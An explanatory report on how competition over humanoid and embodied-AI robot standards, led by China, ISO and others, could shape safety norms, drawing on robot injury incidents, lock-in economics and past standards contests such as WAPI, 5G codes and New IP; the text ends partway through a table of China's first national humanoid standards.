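# How competition over embodied AI standards could shape international safety norms

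## Embodied AI and the bodies that write its standards

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body. The body can be a factory arm, a four-legged inspection robot, a delivery cart or a humanoid, a robot shaped roughly like a person. Chinese official documents call the field "embodied intelligence". A draft guideline from China's industry ministry, summarised in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), defines humanoids as AI-driven "intelligent terminals" with human-like forms and capabilities that can perform complex tasks autonomously. Humanoids are a small part of robotics, but the contest over standards is sharpest around them because their rules are still unsettled and China, the international standards bodies, the European Union and the United States are all working on rules at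 once.

A conventional industrial robot repeats a path that an engineer programmed into it. Many newer machines run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. One model can handle many tasks, including some that nobody programmed step by step. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, reports that the Chinese company Galbot developed such models for industrial work and in March 2026 announced successful tests on the production lines of the battery maker CATL. Galbot also supplies robots to pharmacies in a project with the delivery company Meituan. Homes are harder for robots to work in. A customer told Fortune (2026) that it was "amazing" to watch a helper robot sort the shoes at her doorway, but she also found the robot not very efficient and too big for a small house.

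A robot's mistake can send a moving mass into a person or a shop window, whereas someone reading a chatbot's wrong sentence can ignore it. Dust or a reflection can confuse the robot's cameras, its model can misjudge what is in front of it, a motor can overheat, or a part can wear out. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that the G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, weighs about 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and has joints that can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque. At the end of a limb half a metre long, 100 newton metres produces a steady push of about 200 newtons, the weight of a 20-kilogram sack. A swinging leg hits harder because it also carries momentum.

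Three reports from China in 2026 describe robots striking children at public shows. In March, a humanoid dancing in a Shaanxi shopping mall hit a child in the face with its arm. It had not detected the child and continued its routine, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). On June 1, a robot, probably a G1, kicked a boy in the abdomen at a scenic area in Xinjiang. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, it was performing martial-arts moves near children, reportedly without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes the worst injury of the three, in which a Unitree humanoid at a science museum in Hubei kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and she lost four teeth. The OECD,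 an intergovernmental economic organisation, generates these summaries with AI, so their accounts of causes deserve some caution. But in all three cases, the robot was performing a routine within reach of a child. These failures are more ordinary than a model choosing a harmful action, and a barrier might have prevented them.

### How many robots, and whose

There are still few humanoid robots, and counts of them differ. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story from July, cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that around 15,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, and one by the bank Barclays that the Chinese share was around 85%. The Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 that year, while their American rivals Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

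The 2026 numbers are much larger. For the first half of the year, TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100 units, Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, and the research firm IDC nearly 25,000, a rise of 432% on the year before according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a Chinese industry committee's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. Counterpoint's newest figures are over 16,000 units for the third quarter and over 38,000 since January, as reported on December 4 in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

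Some of this spread is the usual noise of market research, but part of it may come from the lack of a shared definition. Counterpoint's account of humanoid makers includes Galbot's S1, which has two arms and moves on wheels. An analyst who defined humanoids as having legs would exclude it.

China's share also needs care, because reports of IDC's data give two different figures. TechNode has 77.9%, while Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) has 95%. The two are consistent if the lower figure is the share of robots sold in China and the higher one is the share made by Chinese companies. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) suggests this, since it gives AgiBot over 45% of the "domestic market", which is about what 8,600 units come to out of 19,000. If so, roughly one humanoid in six is a Chinese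 product sold abroad, and most of the practical experience of running these machines among people is accumulating inside China. That experience matters for standards because committees tend to give weight to participants who bring data.

Shipment forecasts are best treated as a guide to the market's direction rather than its exact size. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast that shipments would exceed 510,000 in 2030, growing nearly 95% a year, which implies about 18,000 in 2025. By September, IDC had raised its 2030 forecast to more than 750,000.

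### Standards and technical regulations

A standard is a published technical specification, agreed in a recognised body, that is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A technical regulation is a product requirement that the law makes compulsory. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade makes the same distinction. A manufacturer can lawfully sell a robot that doesn't meet a voluntary standard, if a buyer will accept it, but not one that breaks a technical regulation. China's "mandatory national standards" are technical regulations in the WTO's terms, despite their name.

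Robots need several kinds of standard. Vocabulary standards define terms such as "humanoid", which determines whether a machine on wheels counts as one. Data standards specify how to record and label what robots sense and do, so that one company can train a model on another's recordings. Interface standards let parts from different makers work together, such as one firm's hand and another's arm. Safety requirements set limits on the machine, such as how hard it may press against a person. Test methods specify how to check those limits, including which sensor to use, which part of the body to test and how many trials to run.

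Standards for vocabulary, test methods and data can settle a safety question before anyone drafts a safety requirement. If a vocabulary classes a robot that greets shoppers as a "service robot", it has to meet different requirements than if it were classed as industrial. A limit on contact force means little until a test method specifies where the sensor goes. The choice of what to record in a dataset also affects safety, since a model can't easily learn to avoid near misses that nobody logged.

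*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that key safety standards have been slow to adapt to the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standardisation. A committee writing a rule on, say, tampering with a robot over its network therefore has less published work to draw on than one limiting contact force.

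### Who may take part

Three international organisations and two professional bodies matter most for robots. They differ chiefly in whom they admit.

| Body | Members | Who can work on a standard |
|---|---|---|
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | National standards bodies, one per country | Experts whom the national bodies nominate; outside organisations with liaison status |
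| International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), for electrical and electronic technology | National committees, one per country | As in ISO |
| ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency | Governments, with companies, research bodies and universities in separate paying categories | Delegates of members; temporary focus groups also admit outsiders |
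| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | Engineers and other individuals, with company membership for standards work | Individuals or companies, depending on the project |
| ASTM International, which began as an American society for testing materials | Individuals and organisations from any country, for a fee | Members |

A national body is the organisation that represents a country in ISO or IEC and casts its vote. China's national body in ISO is the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency. The American one is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, and Germany and Sweden also have non-governmental bodies. A robot maker can't join ISO as a company, so it has to send people to the committee at home that prepares the national position, and usually has to pay for their time and travel. A multinational with subsidiaries in several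 countries can do this in each of them.

Governments are themselves members of the ITU, so a ministry has a more direct role there than in ISO. IEEE and ASTM are open to anyone who pays and takes part, so a small firm or a university laboratory can advance a proposal without first persuading a national committee. Specifications from either body therefore lack the approval of national delegations, but many IEEE and ASTM standards have spread worldwide without it.

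### ISO/TC 299, the robotics committee

ISO's technical committee 299 (ISO/TC 299) covers robotics, except for toys and military applications. In mid-2026 ISO listed 33 participating members, or P-members, which are national bodies that take part in the work and have a duty to vote, and 10 observing members. The committee had published 34 standards, counting updates, and had another 23 under development. The Swedish Institute for Standards holds the secretariat, so it circulates drafts, organises meetings and keeps the work to ISO's procedures. This role gives Sweden no additional vote, but it lets the institute see everything early. The committee has provisionally scheduled its next meeting for Stockholm in April 2027.

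Experts serving in a personal capacity draft the standards in working groups. There are fifteen of these, plus a joint group with the IEC on medical robots and an advisory group for the chair. Working group 1 handles vocabulary, group 2 the safety of service robots, and group 3 industrial safety. Group 6 works on modules for service robots. Group 8 gathers biomechanical data on what contact with a robot does to a human body. Group 10 works on how industrial mobile robots communicate with one another, and group 16 on humanoid robot datasets.

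Group 12 is the most relevant group for humanoids. It covers the safety of "dynamically stable" robots, which stay upright only through continuous active control, whether on legs or on wheels. Its full title limits it to *industrial* mobile robots, which clearly includes a humanoid that carries boxes in a warehouse. Judging by the title, a humanoid that dances in a shopping mall would have to be covered by the service robot group or by some later extension of group 12's work.

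TC 299 also exchanges documents with neighbouring committees, including those for machinery safety, household appliances and artificial intelligence. Four outside organisations (IEEE, the International Federation of Robotics, the European association euRobotics and the World Federation of Engineering Organizations) have the closest form of liaison, which lets them contribute to drafts but not vote. They represent engineers, researchers and the robot industry. None is a consumer association or trade union, so the consumers and workers who will be near the robots have to take part through their national bodies, if at all.

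### Safety assumptions

A safety assumption is something a committee takes for granted about hazards, people or surroundings when it writes a standard. Committees need these assumptions because no standard can cover every place a machine might be used. But a manufacturer can follow every clause and still sell a dangerous machine if people use it in surroundings the committee didn't have in mind.

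One long-standing assumption in industrial robotics is that robots work behind a fence or among trained staff, away from the public, so standards need not address risks to small children. Most humanoids are used elsewhere. Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments for the first half of 2026 put 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehousing and logistics. Service and guidance took about 19%, and over 60% went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. TechNode's August report seems to conflict with this, putting industrial and commercial uses together above 70%, but "commercial" may well include robots rented out to dance or used as shop guides. The trend is towards more contact with the public. The Chinese finance portal 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), drawing on Counterpoint's third-quarter data, attributed the great majority of the growth to robots serving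 consumers in parks, shops and other public places. According to Infox.ru, AgiBot alone may have close to 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong amusement parks by the end of 2026.

Another assumption is that a stopped machine is safe. On a factory arm, the emergency stop cuts the power, brakes lock the joints, and the hazard ends in a moment. But a two-legged robot stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Cutting the power makes it fall, and it may hit the person who pressed the button.

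Machinery standards have also generally been written on the assumption that a machine's behaviour is fixed when it is sold. A laboratory tests a sample, and the result holds for every unit of that product because they all behave alike and continue to do so over time. That assumption is much less secure when a learned model controls the machine. AgiBot, for example, planned to launch GO-3, the next generation of the AI model for its robots, in autumn 2026. If a manufacturer sends such a model to robots already in use, they may move differently around people from the tested sample, even though their hardware and certificate have not changed.

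## How states and firms have locked in technical choices before

A committee can write an assumption such as "a stopped machine is safe" into a standard in one sentence, but removing it later is harder because engineers have designed products around it, laboratories have bought equipment to test for it, and customers own machines that depend on it. A technical choice is locked in when switching to an alternative would cost more than it is worth, even if the alternative is better. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, is the best-known account of how markets become locked in. It showed that chance early events can lead a market to settle on the worse of two technologies, even if every buyer chooses rationally.

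### A small model of lock-in

Arthur (1983) begins *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers don't care which side they use, as long as the others use it too. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everyone else joins it.

Many products become more useful as more people adopt them. Sometimes this is because users connect with one another. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge if neighbouring lines use it too. In other cases, the product improves because its makers learn from experience.

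Suppose a buyer's benefit is the product's own value plus b times the number of people who already use it. Product A is worth 10 by itself and product B is worth 8. If both have the same number of users, everyone should buy A. B becomes the better purchase only when it has over 2/b more users than A, enough to outweigh the 2-point difference in value.

If b is 0.01, a hundred users add one point, and B needs a lead of more than 200 users to attract the next buyer. With 300 users, A gives that buyer 10 + 3 = 13 points, and with 550 users, B gives 8 + 5.5 = 13.5. The buyer takes B, which makes B slightly more attractive to the next one. A thousand buyers later, B has 1,550 users and gives 23.5 points, while A still gives 13. If all 1,850 people used A, each would get 28.5 points, but nobody switches from B because a user who switched alone would get only about 13.

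With b at 0.1, B needs a lead of more than 20 users, and with b at 0.001 it needs more than 2,000. When B led by 250, a subsidy of just over half a point per buyer would have brought people back to A, but after the next thousand sales it would have taken more than 10.5 points. Arthur concluded that small subsidies can't bring back a technology that the market has excluded, while large ones may drive out its rival instead.

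If all buyers had these preferences, the first would have chosen A, everyone after would have done the same, and B would never have gained its lead. Arthur therefore assumed two groups of buyers who arrive in random order. In an example with two equal groups, one values the products as above and the other values B at 10 and A at 8. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* analyses the difference in users as rising and falling like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Once either product is more than 200 users ahead, both groups buy it from then on. At the start, each product has an even chance of taking the whole market. If a government orders the first 100 units of B, B's chance rises to about 75%.

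Buyers also try to guess what others will choose later. Arthur thought these expectations could be self-fulfilling even with little basis. A vote in a standards body can therefore move a market before anyone has sold a product, because it gives people a reason to expect that others will adopt the chosen standard.

### Patents, drafts and coordination at home

In Arthur's model, nobody owns or promotes either technology. Real technologies usually have sponsors, who try to get an early lead by influencing the standard before most buyers choose.

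Patents give companies one motive to push for their own technology as the standard. A patent is "standards-essential" when nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. According to Carnegie Endowment (2023), a company whose patented technology becomes the global standard gets a head start in the market and royalties from everyone else. Standards bodies commonly ask patent holders to license on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which limits the royalties but not the head start.

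A company that brings a tested design to a committee also has an advantage over rivals that are still working on the problem. Qualcomm (2023), the American chip company, says it began developing its error-correcting code for 5G more than a decade before 5G, then promoted and demonstrated it in the standards body. Chinese firms prepare in a similar way. According to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019), China had long worked to make international standards match how its products already functioned. When that succeeds, only foreign competitors have to redesign their products.

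The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli developed a theory of which countries win in international standards bodies. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) treated standards as instruments of governance. Their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011), summarised in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), argues that a country's firms need to learn early what an international committee is planning and then present a single position. Some countries have domestic institutions that are good at spreading this information and settling disagreements before the international meeting. The book's chapter on ISO and IEC, *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, predicts that countries with coordinated, hierarchical systems will do better in those two bodies.

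Büthe and Mattli were thinking mainly of disputes between Americans and Europeans. In *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, Wouters applies their theory to China, where the government and companies work closely together. But Wouters adds that Western governments also work with their companies, and that they long used the same organisations to spread their own norms.

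China has also gained senior posts. Zhao Houlin led the ITU from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese nationals have served as presidents of ISO and the IEC. Baron and Kanevskaia, in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, cite testimony by US officials that Huawei's growing number of leadership posts could lead to standards that disadvantage American companies. Klotz (2023), in *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation*, argues that daily technical work shapes the content of ITU standards more than the secretary-general does. In two of the four contests below, Chinese proposals failed at the ITU while Zhao was in charge, which supports Klotz's argument.

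### WAPI, the wireless standard that ISO rejected

Early Wi-Fi networks encrypted data with a 40-bit key that everyone on the network shared, and attackers could easily break the encryption. In 2001, China's Ministry of Information Industry set up a group of research institutes and manufacturers to develop a more secure method. The group produced WAPI, which checks who is joining a wireless network and encrypts what they send. Gao's *WAPI* (2008) covers the method's history from the first plans to the international vote.

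China published WAPI as a national standard in May 2003. In November it announced that from December 1 nobody could make, import or sell wireless equipment that didn't comply. Its encryption algorithm was a state secret, which the government entrusted to eleven Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. Foreign manufacturers had to reach an agreement with one of these companies, many of which were their competitors.

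After foreign companies protested, the Chinese government gave them until June 2004 to comply with its WAPI requirement. But Intel announced in April that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips, and the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China. China had no good substitute, because only one computer maker, Founder, had certified WAPI products, and its access points were expensive and incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. The US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative also wrote to the Chinese government to object. On April 21, 2004, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely. In return, the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's wish for "market economy status" in the WTO.

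China then took WAPI to ISO and the IEC, where it competed with 802.11i, IEEE's security upgrade for Wi-Fi. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese experts due at a meeting in Orlando in November 2004. The organisers of a later meeting in Frankfurt took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out. ISO then put both texts to a ballot. Voting on the WAPI draft, ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), ran from October 7, 2005 to March 7, 2006. According to ISO figures reported by IT World Canada, WAPI received 8 votes in favour and 17 against, while 802.11i won by 24 to 3.

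The vote confirmed an existing lock-in. IEEE told the national bodies that more than 200 million devices could already use 802.11i, which would also work with older Wi-Fi equipment. Even if each device added only a ten-millionth of a point to the value of 802.11i in the model above, together they would add 20 points. Gao considers WAPI's technology more advanced, but outsiders couldn't easily check that while its algorithm was secret. According to InformationWeek, some ISO members objected that WAPI's development had been relatively closed. They also could not rule out a hidden way to read encrypted messages.

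IEEE also had the advantage that ISO routinely adopted its Wi-Fi standards. A member of IEEE's working group told IT World Canada that nobody had ever brought in a rival proposal from outside. IEEE lobbied so intensely during the ballot that some ISO members remarked on it. In a separate article, IT World Canada reported that the company that developed WAPI also accused Intel of backroom politicking, although losing sides often make such accusations.

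WAPI, China's wireless security standard, reflected a judgement about who should control encryption. China's government treated the algorithm as a matter of state security and chose which companies could see it. The ISO members who objected wanted to examine the algorithm before relying on it. China continued to favour its own wireless technology in government purchasing, which didn't require ISO's approval.

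### Polar codes, LDPC and the division of 5G

Radio signals pick up errors, so a phone uses a channel code to add extra data that lets the receiver correct them. In 2016, 3GPP, the industry partnership that writes mobile network specifications, had to choose a channel code for 5G. TechNode (2018) lists three candidates: LDPC codes, which Qualcomm led; polar codes, which Huawei led; and the turbo codes used in 4G, which LG and NEC supported.

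LDPC codes date from the 1960s, and polar codes were much newer. At a meeting in Lisbon in October 2016, companies including Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC and Sony argued that polar codes carried significant risk because nobody had yet built a commercial implementation (3GPP, *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data*, 2016). The working group was under pressure to decide because it had already concluded that it would use that meeting to choose the code for the data channel, which carries what users send and receive (3GPP, *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data*, 2016).

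Only Huawei voted to use polar codes alone for that channel. Most Chinese manufacturers preferred to combine polar codes with LDPC, Lenovo voted for LDPC alone, and LDPC won. In November, at a meeting in Reno, polar codes won the control channel, which carries the short messages that coordinate phones and base stations. Signals Research Group, whose analysts attended, called the result "an agreement of sorts" in *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016). A Lenovo vice president quoted in China Policy's *Global 5G standards* said a proposal needed more than 71% of the votes. If so, Chinese firms probably could not have won the control channel by themselves.

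Makers of 5G phones and base stations therefore had to support both codes. The compromise was possible because the two channels do separate jobs and neither side had an installed base of 5G equipment to defend. The patents also gave companies on both sides something to gain. ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* found, in a rough search, that LDPC patents were spread fairly evenly across the industry. Huawei held about 23% of the granted polar patents, but Qualcomm had the largest share of pending polar applications and so stood to earn money from its rival's code as well.

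Of the four contests, this one had the least to do with values, because neither code affects who may use the network or whether the government can listen in. It became a national political issue only later, in May 2018, when Chinese internet users discovered Lenovo's vote and accused the company of betraying Huawei. Sixth Tone reported that Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, defended the company in a public letter and agreed that Chinese companies should be united. Chinese companies may well remember that episode when they disagree with a national champion in a robotics committee.

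### Facial recognition at the ITU

In September 2017, China Telecom, a state-owned operator, submitted *Proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* to the ITU's study group on multimedia. The work attracted little public attention until December 2019, when the Financial Times reported on leaked documents. ZTE and the camera maker Dahua were also proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

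The proposed standard set out what a facial recognition system should do. The uses Wouters lists include identifying suspects, police checks of identity cards, employee attendance and tracking people's movements. The European Commission objected that the draft had no safeguards for privacy or personal data. Such a standard lacks the network effects of a telephone system, since one city's cameras work no better when another city's cameras meet the same requirements. It can still spread through governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, which often adopt ITU standards as policy, partly because some of them lack the resources to write their own.

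China Telecom had put the draft through a fast approval procedure for technical texts. The Commission argued that the draft belonged in the traditional procedure, which the ITU uses for texts with policy or regulatory implications. ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017) shows that the draft changed procedure in 2020. At a meeting that December, twenty EU countries, the Commission, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan opposed the draft. A China Telecom employee chaired the meeting, but it did not reach consensus. The group agreed to stop work in April 2021.

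Work on other video surveillance standards continued. ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018) lists the same two editors as the facial recognition draft, along with a third, and it stayed in the fast procedure. ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025) shows that the study group consented to the text in October 2025, sending it for final comments. The text lists public security among its uses. The ITU had already approved *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022), with support from Huawei, China Telecom, China Mobile and Dahua. Western governments had stopped the facial recognition standard, but vehicle recognition can also help the police follow drivers.

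A single data field in a technical standard can contain a value judgement. According to Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*, the surveillance research firm IPVM found an identifier for ethnicity in a Chinese domestic standard. This field lets a database sort people by ethnic group, and every supplier that follows the data format has to provide for it.

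### New IP

Devices on the internet exchange data using a set of rules called TCP/IP. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body in which anyone can take part, maintains these rules. In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to study a replacement called "New IP". Huawei argued that the existing rules were unsuited to future applications.

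European governments soon opposed the New IP proposal. They saw no evidence that the existing standards bodies had failed to meet new needs, and they feared that New IP would divide the internet into networks under local control. Its sponsors gave it a less conspicuous name, "New Vertical Communication Networks", and kept promoting it. Wouters reports that about 100 Chinese participants attended a meeting on December 11, 2020, where Burundi spoke in favour on behalf of ten African countries. All the EU member states, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan opposed it. The study group found no consensus at its next plenary meeting and ended the discussion.

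Analysts still disagree about how dangerous New IP was. Mueller and Yoo's *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (2023) describes the prevailing view that Beijing wanted to replace the internet's liberal values with ones friendlier to authoritarian governments. Hoffmann, Lazanski and Taylor's *Standardising the splinternet* (2020) argues that Chinese standards could fragment the internet and that China uses bodies such as the ITU to legitimise its technology. The Internet Governance Project's *About That Chinese Reinvention of the Internet* (2020) dismisses press reports about New IP as a "mini panic" and accuses Taylor's consultancy of feeding it. The IETF's own newer protocol, IPv6, had failed to replace its predecessor in twenty years, so a Chinese proposal from outside the IETF had far worse prospects.

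New IP probably could not have replaced TCP/IP worldwide, as the Internet Governance Project argued, but a government could still have used an ITU standard to justify building a separate network at home. That could have locked the country in to its own system even if the rest of the world did not adopt it. Choosing the ITU was also a judgement about values, since governments have more power there than in the IETF. Chatham House found that Chinese delegates continued to introduce parts of New IP in smaller proposals, at the ITU and elsewhere.

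### Would the same methods work for robots?

The installed base of older equipment did much to defeat WAPI and New IP. Polar codes arrived when mobile operators were already preparing for new equipment. Humanoid robots are at a similarly early stage, with so few in use that a new standard would make few existing machines obsolete. Manufacturers have, however, spent decades building production lines and safety procedures around factory arms.

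China's market position is also stronger than it was in 2004. It could not enforce WAPI then because its computer makers depended on foreign chips and had no competitive product of their own. Chinese companies now make most humanoids, so China would still have plenty of domestic suppliers if foreign firms boycotted a Chinese robot standard, although some of those suppliers may still need foreign parts.

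Coordination at home mattered less in these contests than Büthe and Mattli's theory might suggest. China lost the contest over WAPI despite being united behind it, while Huawei's polar codes won half of the 5G settlement even though Chinese companies were split. The theory's emphasis on early involvement fits these cases better. IEEE had published its first Wi-Fi standard in 1997, four years before China's group began work, whereas Huawei took part in the 5G discussions from the start. Openness also helped, because other companies could study and test polar codes but had to trust that WAPI was secure.

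Robots fit Arthur's model less well than phones do. A phone with its own private channel code can't connect to the network, but a humanoid that greets shoppers can do its job even if it is the only one of its make in the city. In the model, the benefit of additional users therefore soon levels off. If other users can never add more than 1 point, product B is worth at most 9, while A is worth 10 even with no other users, so buyers who prefer A will keep buying it however popular B becomes. Arthur noted that two competing technologies can share a market under such conditions. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine did so until the 1920s, for the related reason that each suited different grades of cotton.

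Some parts of robotics have stronger network effects than others. Warehouse operators want robots that can communicate with one another, and makers of robot hands want them to fit many arms. Training data may create the strongest effect, if robots improve as more of them record their work in the same format. Lock-in is therefore more likely in data and interfaces than in complete robots. A company could dominate either while its rivals continued to sell different robots.

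Safety standards, like the ITU's surveillance standards, can spread without any network effect. A government or large buyer may copy one into its requirements because it has no robotics experts to write its own. Manufacturers then design for the test and laboratories buy the equipment for it, which makes a later change expensive. Opponents noticed the facial recognition draft because it dealt openly with police and suspects. A robot test method is likely to draw less scrutiny, since a choice such as using only an adult-sized dummy may look like a technical detail. A robot could pass that test without anyone having measured what it would do to a child.

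## China's national programme for robot standards

China's robot standards programme dates from 2023, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a policy on humanoid robots that included research on a standards roadmap. By the end of 2026, several committees were working on dozens of projects. Nearly all the standards they have finished are voluntary, but on December 2, 2026, MIIT proposed nine mandatory ones.

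### The committees and the firms

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set up MIIT/TC08, its committee for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, in December 2025. Under MIIT's 2024 plan, *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, the committee drafts industry standards, the voluntary standards that a Chinese ministry issues for its own sector. The plan gave priority to standards for perception, manipulation, interfaces between core parts, and simulation and testing. Safety was one of the five parts of the planned system, but work on "safety and ethics" was to begin with only preliminary research.

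MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) has 76 names. The chair, Xie Shaofeng, comes from the ministry. Two of the five deputy chairs are Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, whose companies compete for first place in the market. About half the members work for companies, all of them Chinese, including Huawei, Xiaomi, UBTECH and the appliance maker Haier. Another 14 work for universities. Nobody on the list represents a consumer association, a trade union, a hospital or a care home. ISO's robotics committee has a similar gap among its closest liaison partners.

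The committee's safety discussions also mostly involve manufacturers and engineers. At its plenary meeting in July 2026, the named speakers on a safety and ethics panel were four company executives and an engineering professor (Jiang, 2026, *聚焦人形机器人与具身智能，这场会议在浙江召开*).

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under MIIT, links TC08 to national committees on artificial intelligence, data and cybersecurity. CESI runs the secretariats of those committees, one of its engineers is a deputy secretary-general of TC08, and its experts co-chair the working group on AI and computing. By early 2026 it had led or managed 12 national and industry standard projects on robots and embodied intelligence, according to *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* from SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China.

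A separate body, the National Technical Committee for Robot Standardization, manages the first national standards for humanoids. Its secretariat is at a machinery-industry automation institute in Beijing, while CESI comes from the electronics industry. National standards are meant to set general requirements, and industry standards are meant to add detail on components and tests.

In practice the committees overlap, and China's programme is less centrally planned than it appears in a single official chart. SESEC listed the AI committee's project on grading the intelligence of embodied AI as cancelled. By October 2026, however, a guidance document with almost the same title was awaiting approval, and in November MIIT published its own grading standard for humanoids.

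### From 52 standards to a target of 100

TC08 made its public debut in Beijing on February 28, 2026, when it released a standards system that it had developed with more than 120 research institutes, companies and users. The system is a framework for sorting existing standards and finding gaps, and contains no technical requirements itself. It has six parts:

- *Foundational and common standards* cover matters that all the other parts need, such as terminology.
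- *Brain-inspired intelligence and intelligent computing* covers a robot's AI models, from the collection of data to training and use. Chinese engineers often call the model that plans a task the "large brain" and the one that controls movement the "small brain".
- *Limbs and components* includes hands and joints.
- *Complete systems and integration* deals with the assembled robot.
- *Applications* covers how to develop, operate and maintain robots for particular jobs.
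- *Safety and ethics* applies throughout a robot's life, so it overlaps with the other five.

Standards in the applications part can be narrow. In July, MIIT asked for comments on proposed standards, including ones for humanoids in electrical substations and home appliance factories. Wheeled and tracked robots already inspect substations but can't reach about 30% of the inspection points, according to *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Tang, 2026). China Southern Power Grid, which runs substations, and the appliance makers Haier and Hisense have seats on TC08.

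At the February event, TC08 also published a first list of 52 standards. Much of the underlying work was at an early stage. SESEC's table of 14 related projects, most of them under CESI's committees, showed none as finished.

On August 24, MIIT turned the framework into a draft national guideline with the same six parts. It calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, and for more than 200 companies to promote and apply them. The ministry's principles include writing the most urgently needed standards first and updating the system as the technology changes, according to *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (Zhou, 2026). The comment period closed on September 23. MIIT does not seem to have issued a final version, as Sina Tech's *9项人形机器人强制国标公开征求意见* (2026) still described the guideline as a draft on December 8.

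The target looks ambitious but possible. China issued six national standards for humanoids in September and five industry standards in November. If it published another eleven every three months throughout 2027 and 2028, it would have 99. MIIT has approved 14 more industry projects, and Securities Times' *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* announced that drafting of a national series of test methods began in August. But such a target rewards quantity, and a committee can finish a standard for robot hands sooner than it can work out how a falling robot injures people.

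The five November standards took effect at once. Two deal with training grounds and training data, one with capability grades, and the other two with electric joints and dexterous hands. None of the five is mainly about safety.

### The first six national standards

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots are all recommended ("GB/T") rather than mandatory ("GB"). The government approved their development in spring 2025, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the finished standards on September 28, 2026, and they take effect on April 1, 2027.

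Five of the six standards form a series of technical requirements covering general rules, environmental perception (GB/T 48317.2), decision-making and planning, motion control, and manipulation. The sixth standard sets out how to build and use a simulation platform, so that different companies can test their robots in the same virtual scenes and compare the results.

Companies and research centres did much of the drafting. Hua reports in *首批人形机器人技术国标立项* that UBTECH led the manipulation standard and the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center led motion control. Unitree, UBTECH, Xiaomi, the Pujiang National Laboratory and the touch-sensor company Daimon worked on the perception standard, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Gasgoo reports that the group included its members' practices for using touch sensors and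 collecting data from physical contact. A company that already builds robots this way has less to change to meet the standard than one that relies on cameras alone.

Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) interviewed E Lei, who is responsible for standards at the Beijing centre, and gives some of the numbers:

| Subject | Value in the standards |
|---|---|
| Walking speed near people | 0.5 metres per second at most (recommended) |
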